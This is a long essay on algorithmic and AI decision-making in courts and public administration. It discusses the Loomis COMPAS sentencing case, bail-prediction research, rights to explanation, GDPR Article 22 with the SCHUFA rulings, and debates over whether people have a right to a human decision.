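Courts have mostly used AI to assist with decisions and left the binding decision to a person. Frankfurt's district court has tested a system called Frauke, which drafts judgments in airline passengers' claims, and Taiwan has tested one that drafts whole judgments in drunk-driving and fraud cases. In both places judges revise and finalize the text. Estonia has a semi-automated procedure for money claims of up to 7,000 euros, supervised by officials. *Učinkovitost algoritama u pravosuđu pravno i moralno upitna*, the Croatian report from Bug that describes these examples, adds that guidance to judges generally permits summaries, translation and searches for precedent but advises against using AI to decide.

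In December 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued guidelines for courts. HackerNoon's *Courts Are Drowning in Cases* describes them as 15 principles for developing and using AI in line with human rights, covering a tool's whole life cycle. In an earlier UNESCO survey, 44% of the judicial staff who responded had used AI for work, and only 9% had received any training or information about it. The UN's special rapporteur Margaret Satterthwaite goes further than UNESCO and holds that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge.

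India had more than 56 million pending cases in June 2026, which gives it one of the strongest practical reasons to automate, but it will not let AI judge them, according to *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026). In the United States, a federal appeals court commented in February 2026 on a trial judge who had told a newspaper how he used AI in an election case. The court quoted a senator's statement that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not come to think that judges outsource their work, according to Reason's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). Still, surveys suggest that a majority of federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

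Consent may allow machines to decide disputes. The American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes privately for parties who have agreed to use it, has developed an AI-driven platform. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, has suggested that courts might come to accept automated rulings in low-value civil disputes, especially if both sides agree. Two companies that want a quick answer about an unpaid invoice may not care whether anyone takes responsibility for it, but a defendant facing prison cannot consent as freely as they can.

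In the same remarks, which the Bulgarian report *AI искове, AI съдия* recounts, Lord Sales warned about having a human check the machine's work, the arrangement most courts now prefer. He said that people accept a machine's answers more readily as it becomes more reliable, until the human checker approves its answers without checking them. He also feared that judges who stop researching and writing will lose the ability to tell when an answer is wrong. A judge who has lost that ability can't answer for a draft in the way Tasioulas has in mind, even if she signs it.

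## A secret risk score at a criminal sentencing

When Judge Scott Horne sentenced Eric Loomis in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, he had a computer program's assessment of how likely Loomis was to commit another crime, but could not find out how the program had reached it. Loomis's appeal became the best-known American case on risk scores. Horne chose the sentence himself and gave reasons for it, so the case is a test of how much a human decision-maker adds.

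### What the judge had in front of him

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them.

Horne ordered a background report, which came with an assessment from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections officials choose supervision and treatment. COMPAS uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any new offense, and a new violent offense. Loomis scored high on all three. A high score means that an offender resembles people in a comparison group who often committed crimes, but it does not give his own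 chance of committing one. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never been violent.

Loomis could see the scores and his answers to 21 questions, which included 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Northpointe treated the calculation of the scores as a trade secret and did not disclose how the program weighed each factor. Loomis could have corrected the number of arrests if it was wrong, but he had no way to argue that the program gave arrests too much weight.

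The background report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

### The ruling

Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, argued that using or even considering the score violated his client's right to due process. Loomis had a right to accurate information that he could check, to a sentence for him as an individual and not as a member of a statistical group, and to a sentence that did not depend on his being a man. (COMPAS took gender into account, though the two sides could not agree on how.)

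The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three arguments. The court reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could have checked his answers or pointed to other facts that cast doubt on the scores. It added that a score could help a judge reach an individual sentence if she considered it with everything else. It also reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. Loomis had argued that even a true generalization about men may be an improper reason to lock one of them up. The court's answer relied mostly on accuracy, so it is a small legal version of the better decision argument.

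The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider a score when assessing, for example, whether an offender can live safely in the community, but not when deciding whether to send him to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The score cannot be the determining factor, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain scores must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.

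### Protection or a signature

These rules protect defendants from a judge who has no reasons except the score, but it is doubtful that they protected Loomis. At the sentencing, Horne had listed the score among his reasons. The court still found that he had given it little or no weight, mainly because he said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. That may be true, but he was defending his own decision, and nobody could check. He had also never seen most of the warnings that the court now considered necessary, and this made no difference to the result.

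Horne explained that the score had reinforced his other reasons. But COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which was already one of those reasons. A judge who considers twelve arrests, and then a score calculated partly from them, has counted the arrests twice. With a published formula, a judge could work out how much of the score was new information. The secrecy therefore made it harder for Horne to reason well and for Loomis to object.

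Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. It is hard to see how a defendant could show that a judge had relied on the score, since in nearly every case with a high score the judge can also cite a long record or a serious offense. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), doubted that the warnings would make judges more skeptical, because they do not indicate how strong the criticisms of COMPAS are and most judges cannot evaluate the tool themselves.

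Justice Shirley Abrahamson reported that her own court had trouble understanding COMPAS. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked how it worked, and the lawyers for both sides had few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant, the seller of COMPAS, announced that the court had affirmed the tool's use. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

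Horne made the decision and answered for it, at least in the sense that Loomis could appeal and a higher court examined Horne's reasons. Horne could explain why the crime was serious and why Loomis's record counted against him, but he could not explain the score. Northpointe presumably could, but it did not have to answer to Loomis. The ruling let judges keep using a score they could not explain, as long as they also had other reasons for the sentence.

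### The case for prediction

The best reason to accept risk scores is that judges make bad predictions, which harm other people. The classic evidence is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which studied bail hearings in New York City between 2008 and 2013. At these hearings, judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so they had one main thing to predict. The researchers trained a program to predict it from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, without using race. The program combined many small decision trees, each of which corrected errors left by the earlier ones.

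One cannot simply compare the program's decisions with the judges', because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge jails a man because he tells her he is leaving town. His file looks the same as those of people who came back to court, so a program that sees only the file would release him, and the comparison would wrongly count his release as a success.

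Kleinberg and his coauthors could get around this because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released and had the program choose the riskiest to jail, until the share jailed matched a stricter judge's. Everyone the program chose had in fact been released, so the researchers knew how each of them had behaved. At the same jailing rate, the program prevented more failures than the stricter judges did.

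To estimate the effect on the whole city, they had to assume how the people whom even lenient judges had jailed would have behaved if released. They first assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, then checked how much worse the jailed group would have to be to undo the result. In one simulation, the program reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. ("Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court.) It could do this while reducing racial disparities. Judges had released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

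They also built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the case file, and it outperformed the judges it imitated. What the judges picked up in the courtroom beyond the file seems, on average, to have made their predictions worse, which is awkward for anyone who values a judge's attention to the individual.

If these estimates are roughly right, a great many people who would have come back to court sat in jail. They were decision-subjects too, and telling them that a human being considered their case does little to justify their detention to them.

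Later work on New York supports the claim about judges. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reports. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) adds that this kind of prediction is extremely hard for anyone, even an experienced judge. The University of Chicago Crime Lab has since built an algorithm for the city with support from a nonprofit agency. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the original bail study, discuss it. An algorithm can still discriminate against Black defendants even if it receives no information about race.

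### Risk tools in use

The New York simulations assumed that judges would follow the program's recommendations. In practice, judges see the score and then use their own judgment, and the results have been less impressive. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose slightly.

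Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac then examined sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are especially likely to reoffend.

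Many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing, so youth can raise a person's risk and lower the punishment he deserves. A judge who is lenient for that reason is weighing blame, which the prediction leaves out, rather than misjudging the risk. A count of new offenses will include any crimes that result from her leniency, but it doesn't measure whether the sentence was fairer. Giving judges less freedom to depart from the score, as a supporter of risk tools might propose, would make sense if judges were trying to predict crime and failing. The Virginia results don't show how often judges were lenient because they thought young people were less to blame.

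The New York results came from a different program, so they don't show how well COMPAS predicts. A summary cited in the Loomis case put COMPAS's predictive validity between 0.50 and 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss at telling which of two people will reoffend. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables and predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Abrahamson cited a study in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted as well as COMPAS did. The secrecy in Loomis's case therefore seems to have added very little accuracy, and a court could have used a short formula instead.

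### Duties of consideration

Even if a secret score were very accurate, there could be something wrong with using it, the philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023). On their account, people who make important decisions about others owe them duties of consideration. These include epistemic duties about how the decision-maker forms beliefs about the person, and practical duties about how she weighs the facts in deciding what to do. A judge with an opaque score may fail in both, because she can't tell which facts produced it, whether they support the prediction, or whether they ought to count against this defendant. They treat this as a weighty reason against opaque systems, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

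A man on parole might be returned to custody five times, each time for missing meetings with his parole officer because the office was thirty miles away and the only bus had stopped running. He might since have moved around the corner from the office. One question in the COMPAS report is how many times the person has returned to custody while on parole. His answer would be "5+", the same as for a man who went back five times for robbery, and the report has nowhere to record that the bus had stopped running.

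The bus matters to the prediction because it suggests that he will now turn up to meetings. It also matters to blame, because missing a meeting you can't get to is not as bad as skipping one. That difference in blame would remain even if the prediction were perfect, and a man who was certain to miss meetings because there was no bus would need transport more than imprisonment.

When the judge hears about the bus, she should adjust the score, but she can't tell by how much. If a published formula added two points for five returns to custody, she could work out what the score would be without them. With a secret formula, she can only ignore the score, accept it, or guess at an adjustment. The tool makes it harder for even a conscientious judge to give the man proper consideration.

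Wisconsin's corrections department plans for cases like this one. It expects staff to disagree with the assessment in about 10% of cases because of circumstances that the tool does not pick up. Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, want judges to stay open to facts from the defense and the prosecution, since a risk tool bases its estimate for a defendant on a group of people with similar records. They add that a label like "high risk" leads people to imagine a much higher probability than the tool has estimated, so a judge should see the estimated probability and what outcome it refers to.

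Consideration can't mean acting on everything a judge notices, since New York's judges did worse when they went beyond the file. A defendant's slouch may seem informative when it is worthless, and treating it as evidence would itself breach the epistemic duty. A court could let judges depart from a score only for reasons they write down, and later check whether each kind of departure improved the predictions. Judges should stop making the kinds that didn't, at least on grounds of risk. The bus would still matter when judging blame, which can't be checked against a later event.

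The argument counts against a score that can't take the relevant facts into account and a formula that nobody in court can examine. It doesn't require that a human consider those facts. A language model could read a letter about the bus and take it into account, although, as with AI judges, the reasons it writes may not be the ones that determined its decision.

### Explanation as a means of self-defense

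Duties of consideration bind a judge even if the defendant never asks for anything. Other arguments start from what the defendant needs to run his own life and stand up for himself. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases this right on "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their conduct around those rules, and challenge decisions that are mistaken or unfair. This matters most in institutions that people can't avoid and where others have power over them. Her example of what goes wrong is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest Josef K. and never tell him the charge.

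She says that these abilities require different explanations. To plan, a person needs to know what tends to cause the outcome he wants. To challenge a decision, he needs a normative explanation, which gives the rule applied and why applying it was appropriate. Without that explanation, knowing the factor behind a decision is often useless. For example, someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not realize that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure.

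Loomis was in roughly that position. He knew that he had twelve arrests, but not how much they had raised his score or why that score was a reason to refuse probation. An explanation would have been useful in his appeal, though it would have done little for his planning, since he could not undo past arrests.

Vredenburgh accepts that a right must not impose too great a burden, so she does not ask for source code or a full account of each decision. A simplified description of the rules, with free experts to help people understand it, would usually be enough. That seems right for flaws that affect many people, such as a formula that gives too much weight to age. It is less helpful to the man with the bus, who complains that a generally sensible rule goes wrong in his case. He needs someone to look at his file, as the duties of consideration require.

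Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, offer a different basis for the right. When people give a company their data, they can't foresee every way the company will use it, so their consent is incomplete unless they can trust the company to explain itself afterwards. This argument is plausible for a credit card but does not apply well to a criminal court, because the court's authority over Loomis never depended on his consent.

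Each of the two main accounts can also apply without the other. A judge who weighed every relevant fact with great care but refused to give her reasons would have given the defendant consideration and still left him unable to appeal. A prisoner who has no appeal left and no interest in the reasons has less use for an explanation, though he could still complain that nobody had looked properly at his case. I think, as many would, that a person has some interest in understanding why he is spending six years in prison even if he can do nothing about it.

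### Opaque judges and unexplained drugs

One reply is that judges are opaque too. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment never mentioned the sympathy that had apparently influenced them. If we tolerate this in judges, it seems unfair to demand more transparency from a program.

The reply works against anyone who holds that a decision is unacceptable unless we can trace its exact causes. But a person can tell a judge the story about the bus and ask whether it changes anything, and a higher court can overturn her decision if her answer is bad. This check is imperfect, since she may give a good answer that played no part in her decision. Loomis could not ask COMPAS even that question. Vredenburgh applies her argument to bureaucracies as much as to algorithms, so she can accept that judges are sometimes opaque and conclude that they owe better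 explanations too.

The comparison between the risk score and a judge is weakest on secrecy, which was Loomis's strongest complaint. A judge can't publish the workings of her mind, but Northpointe could have published its formula and chose not to. Some systems may have to be complex to be accurate, whereas trade secrecy protects a company's business. European courts have already had to weigh that protection against a person's right to an explanation.

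Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, raises a more difficult objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still use lithium to stabilize moods without fully understanding why it helps. Medicine's explanations have also often been wrong. Doctors have harmed patients with treatments that made sense in theory, which is why a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible theory of how a treatment works. London concludes that verifying a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it gets its results.

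For predictions this is largely right. If a well-tested tool predicts which hospital patients are likely to fall, nurses should use it even if no one can explain why it works. The same goes for predicting who will miss a court date, though these predictions are harder to test. In a drug trial, researchers can observe both the people who got the drug and those who didn't, but courts can't observe what a jailed person would have done if released.

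A doctor gives lithium to help the patient, who can usually refuse it, whereas a court imprisons someone against his will, mostly for the sake of other people, and tells him that he deserves it. A doctor can reasonably tell a patient who wants to feel better, "It works, and we don't know why." The same answer to a prisoner would leave out whether he deserves six years, which no experiment could measure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly noted that sentencing also aims at retribution and deterrence, which COMPAS was not designed to address.

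The difference is smaller when a decision's purpose is closer to medicine's. The COMPAS report had a separate section on an offender's needs, such as treatment for addiction or help finding work, and Loomis did not object to the judge's using it. If a secret formula reliably matched people with programs that helped them, London's argument would apply to it fairly well.

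## The European right not to be judged by a machine alone

Eric Loomis had a human judge but could not find out how a program had calculated his risk score. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and Article 15 entitles people to information about how such decisions work. The GDPR does not apply to criminal investigations, so disputes about these rules tend to concern matters such as credit.

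### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused loan normally has such an effect, but a targeted advertisement normally doesn't. A decision is based solely on automated processing if it takes effect without a person judging the individual case.

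The right has three exceptions. An organization may use an automated decision if it needs one for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own point of view, contest the decision, and ask for a human being to intervene. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

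A bank may therefore be able to refuse a loan automatically, as long as an employee reconsiders the case when the applicant objects. The applicant gets human review, which means that a person checks a machine's output before or after it takes effect.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to escape it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Official guidance requires the employee's review to be meaningful. The legal scholar Aziz Huq points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the GDPR does not explain how to assess this. The employee might have to reconsider the whole case, or only check that the program ran properly. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018) that reviewers often lack the time, context or skills to do more than approve,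 and that some follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

The idea is older than Article 22. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on automated processing that described their personality, and an EU directive of 1995 required member states to create a right much like the one in Article 22. According to Huq, neither had much practical effect. Only one German decision seems to have dealt with the 1995 right, and the court found that the right did not cover credit scoring.

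### Two cases about credit

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the figures to lenders. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for the data behind their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had not decided anything, because the lender had refused the loan.

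The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to someone with a poor score. The judges reasoned that treating only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in people's protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, the agency that had calculated it, would have no duty to explain it. They also held that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions by default, whether or not anyone objects.

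This test depends mainly on how much the machine influenced the decision, with little weight given to who announced it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, by contrast, accepted Judge Horne's assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The European test is harder to satisfy just by having a person sign the decision, though national courts still have to decide how much reliance is "strong". A lender that departs from the score in one case out of ten might or might not count as relying on it strongly.

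The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get that result from their data. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

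Loomis had no such procedure. But in Vredenburgh's terms, this kind of explanation helps people plan more than it helps them challenge a decision.

### Changes in Brussels and London

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the conditions under which organizations may use automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also settle a dispute about the contract exception. At present, someone can argue that a lender does not need to automate a decision because an employee could make it. The proposal would rule out that argument. Both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must approve the change.

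The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations may generally make significant automated decisions if they tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The older restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. In most cases, a person in Britain can therefore ask for human review only after a machine has made the decision.

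### Huq's case against the right

Huq asks whether anything could justify a right to a human decision. He limits the question to decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about bail or welfare. People design every machine, so any program would satisfy a right to some human involvement. The right has to mean that a human exercises judgment after the machine has classified the person. Huq considers four grounds for this right and rejects them all.

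#### Accuracy

Huq argues that a right to a human decision would often fail to protect people from error, because where humans and machines can both do a task, machines often make fewer mistakes, both in wrongly including people and in wrongly leaving them out. He also doubts that anyone has a right to the correct result in their own case. Criminal courts, for example, require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard that tolerates some wrongful convictions. People can instead claim a right to a process with an acceptable rate of error.

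A machine's errors may fall more heavily on one racial group. Huq takes this seriously but thinks that having humans decide doesn't solve it. The common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once, whether a person or a machine decides. Replacing the machine with people could leave the inequality in place and produce more errors.

#### Participation and reasons

People may want to take part in a decision even if doing so doesn't change the result. Huq finds few signs that American law gives weight to this interest. The strongest is a defendant's right to choose a lawyer or represent himself, but most defendants let a lawyer speak for them, so he thinks this right mainly protects the choice of a representative.

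Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her within minutes and may dislike her. A machine would at least not look down on her. He suspects that the demand for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" that our children may not share.

The example of the unpleasant official shows that some human decisions are worse than a machine's, but the applicant could prefer the machine to this official and still have a claim to a better official. Huq's appeal to existing law is also weak evidence about what people are owed, as he partly recognizes. In a footnote, he admits that he may not have a complete answer to the view that the state's moral claim on its citizens depends on letting them take part. This is a large concession because that view is one of the main non-instrumental arguments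 for the right.

People also want to give reasons because reasons can change the result. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. He has three replies:

- Reviewers also make new mistakes, and people who were rightly refused will appeal too. He calls them the Elizabeth Taylors, and a reviewer can't easily tell them from the Catherines.
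- Many laws fix in advance which facts matter. If the speed limit is 50, a driver's good reason for doing 60 is irrelevant, and a human reviewer has nothing to add.
- If the program leaves out something important, the agency should improve the program for everyone. Rescuing one applicant at a time may even delay the repair.

The second reply doesn't fit Taylor's case. She was asking the agency to apply the rule to accurate facts about her, not to make an exception. The third is good advice to the agency but does little for someone who needs a home this month. However, correcting her record doesn't strictly require a human decision, since the agency could fix the data and run the program again.

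European human rights law may offer a better basis for the right. The European Court of Human Rights requires courts to examine the parties' arguments and evidence properly. In *Why a Human Court?*, Górski (2023) argues that AI cannot do this in complicated cases because it cannot follow changing social attitudes or weigh unusual combinations of evidence. He does not think AI judges would necessarily be less independent than human ones. Like Weizenbaum's "cannot", his argument is about what machines are able to do, and language models have already weakened it. If the duty is only to examine the case properly, a machine might eventually satisfy it.

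#### Individual treatment

Some people object that a machine treats them as members of a group, or that the state owes them a reasoned decision. Huq observes that officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that a machine's decisions do have reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. But those reasons are general. They may explain why an agency counts missed payments, but not why it should count one that someone missed while in a coma.

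On groups, he replies that a program can use detailed information about a person, and that human judgment also relies on generalizations. He does find one interesting difference, which he illustrates with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes from the odds alone that the screen is blue, while a friend walking past believes it because the screen looks blue. If the screen was in fact red, the owner was merely unlucky, but something went wrong with the friend's eyesight or the light. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen was showing at the time.

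This could matter for punishment. If courts convicted people on odds alone, obeying the law would protect people less from conviction, so the threat of punishment would deter less. Huq answers that deterrence is the state's interest and not the defendant's, and that governments mostly use these tools to predict. The first answer is too quick, because an innocent person also has an interest in her innocence affecting whether she is convicted. But with predictions, such as who will miss a court date, the event has not happened yet, so people have to rely on odds as much as machines do.

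#### Wider harms

The last ground concerns society as a whole. Automated decisions are cheap, so a government may make more of them, and requiring a human to take part can limit this. Huq's clearest example is armed drones. Machines may also give more power to governments and large companies, because they have the data, and fixed programs may stop the law from developing.

Huq shares some of these worries but thinks an individual right is the wrong remedy, because scattered and often vulnerable people would each have to use it in their own case against a much stronger opponent. He is discouraged by experience with online privacy, where people give up their data for small rewards. He would rather audit the systems or break up the concentrations of power directly. He seems right about remedies for society as a whole, but where nobody is auditing, a weak individual right may be better than none.

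Answerability is not a separate ground among the four, although Tasioulas considers it one of the main things missing when a machine judges. Audits make someone answerable for the system as a whole, while human intervention under Article 22 could make someone answerable for the particular refusal, if the reviewer reads the file and has the power to change the result.

### When a person checks the machine

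Huq's argument depends heavily on his claim that human review tends to add errors. A reviewer can catch the machine's mistakes, overturn correct decisions, or approve everything. Whether review helps depends on how often each happens and how accurate the machine is.

Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 4% of the correct decisions. She fixes 20 mistakes and makes 38 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 68. If the program had got 850 wrong, the same reviewer would fix 340 and wrongly overturn 6 of the 150 correct decisions, leaving 516 mistakes. If the program's error rate is *e*, review reduces errors only if *e* × (share of mistakes caught) is greater than (1 − *e*) × (share of correct decisions overturned). At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong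 decision as a right one.

The studies that Huq cites mostly concern predictions of reoffending. In a 2018 study, probation officers who overrode a statistical tool made the predictions less accurate overall, and a 2016 study of officers supervising federal offenders had a similar result. These results are consistent with the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 argument that simple statistical methods would outperform clinicians' judgment, and with the New York bail research, in which judges who went beyond the file predicted worse.

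Huq's other main example is federal sentencing. The guidelines work like a very simple algorithm, and after a Supreme Court decision in 2005 judges no longer had to follow them. Differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is good evidence that discretion made sentences less consistent, but weaker evidence about whether it caused more errors, since there is no agreed correct sentence to measure against.

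Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of the flags, some 34,000, were false. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that when staff worked with the system, about 44% of fraud findings were false. That is a big improvement for the people who would otherwise have been accused of fraud, though the essay treats it as hardly better than flipping a coin and argues against individual appeals. If the two groups of claims were similar, human involvement prevented about half of the false accusations.

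The essay's other objection is that families with money and education are more likely to contest a decision, including a correct one, so appeals may help them most and leave poorer people with the uncorrected errors. An agency could reduce this problem by reviewing all close cases automatically. Huq considers a version of this in which only people just over the threshold can appeal. He replies that reviewers would still get some of these cases wrong, and that a wrongly reversed bail decision can result in a violent crime.

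These sources offer less evidence on how often reviewers simply approve a machine's decision. In 2020, Huq found no strong evidence that people defer too much to machine learning in particular, though pilots and other operators had long been known to rely too heavily on automation. In a later experiment by Choi and Schwarcz, help from AI improved the legal analysis of weaker law students but made the best students' work worse, which may mean that capable people accept advice they should have ignored.

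This evidence doesn't settle whether to have human review in general. Reviewers who can freely override a well-tested prediction will probably do more harm than good. They are more likely to help when the complaint is about a fact they can check, as with Catherine Taylor, or when nobody has shown that the system works. An agency could learn which situation applies by recording what its reviewers change and checking a sample of both changed and unchanged decisions.

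### A well-calibrated machine or a better decision

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human decision. In statistics, "calibrated" often means that among people given a 30% risk, about 30% go on to do the thing predicted. Huq also requires that the system not rely on flawed training data, that it meet the standards of its industry, and that it respect due process, privacy and equality. Psyche describes enforcing such a right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman instead of individual lawsuits. Designers would have to justify their choices in light of the best technology available.

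He would not use machines for everything. A machine needs something measurable to predict, and he doubts that anyone has a good measure of, say, a teacher's contribution to her pupils. He also excludes decisions with an ethical element, because he sees no reason to think machines could make them in the foreseeable future.

The proposal would have helped the people MiDAS accused, since a competent audit would have found the problem. It offers less to someone a good system misjudges, and Huq accepts this. In Catherine Taylor's case, he would ask whether the system was flawed, and a single mistake doesn't show that it was. Many people would think she has a complaint of her own, even if the program was right about everyone else.

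Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the idea further in *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review. He reads Huq as defending a right to better decisions, whether by humans or by machines. If machines do better in the relevant respects, he sees at least an initial case against any right to a worse human decision. This is the clearest form of the better decision argument. He thinks people may one day demand a right to machine decisions.

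He also thinks many people would prefer them. eBay offers an automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, and customers who have used it are reportedly more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. People who wait years for an official to decide their case might well want something similar. But eBay's customers can shop elsewhere, and their disputes are usually about goods and money, so we can't infer from their satisfaction what the state owes someone who can't refuse its decision.

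The Regulatory Review essay also moves from denying a right to a human decision to asserting a right to the better decision, and that step needs its own defense. If nobody has a right to a human decision, governments are free to use machines, but a right to the better decision would oblige them to do so whenever machines decided better, even if a town had voted to keep its human officials. Coglianese's standard of "better" includes due process, privacy and equality as well as accuracy, which makes this obligation less alarming but also makes it much harder to say which decision is better.

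### Cox's reply to both camps

Courtney Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that both sides have overlooked normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains when all the facts are known. A self-driving car might calculate exactly whom it will injure if it turns and whom if it doesn't. Its designers could know all this and still not know whether it should turn. (Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge.)

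Cox first disputes the argument that only humans can meet a demand like Tasioulas's, that the reasons given for a decision be the ones that produced it. She argues that even an honest and rational judge will sometimes fail to meet it.

In her example, an empty self-driving car is heading for a crowded intersection. A bystander named Turner hacks into it and makes it swerve, saving the crowd but injuring a cyclist named Primo, who sues. On one view of the law, Turner must pay because she used Primo's body as a means of saving others. On the other, public necessity is a complete defense. The judge finds the two views equally likely. Each implies that the answer is obvious and that a wrong ruling would be serious.

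It is rational for him to flip a coin, since he can't do better than even odds. Suppose it favors Turner. If he writes that he flipped a coin, his ruling will be wrong on both views, because each holds that the case has a clear answer. He should therefore give the second view's reasons and leave out the coin. His opinion may be a good justification, but it doesn't describe how he decided. Posner wanted a human to flip the coin so that people could argue about it, but in Cox's example they would be arguing without knowing that a coin had been flipped.

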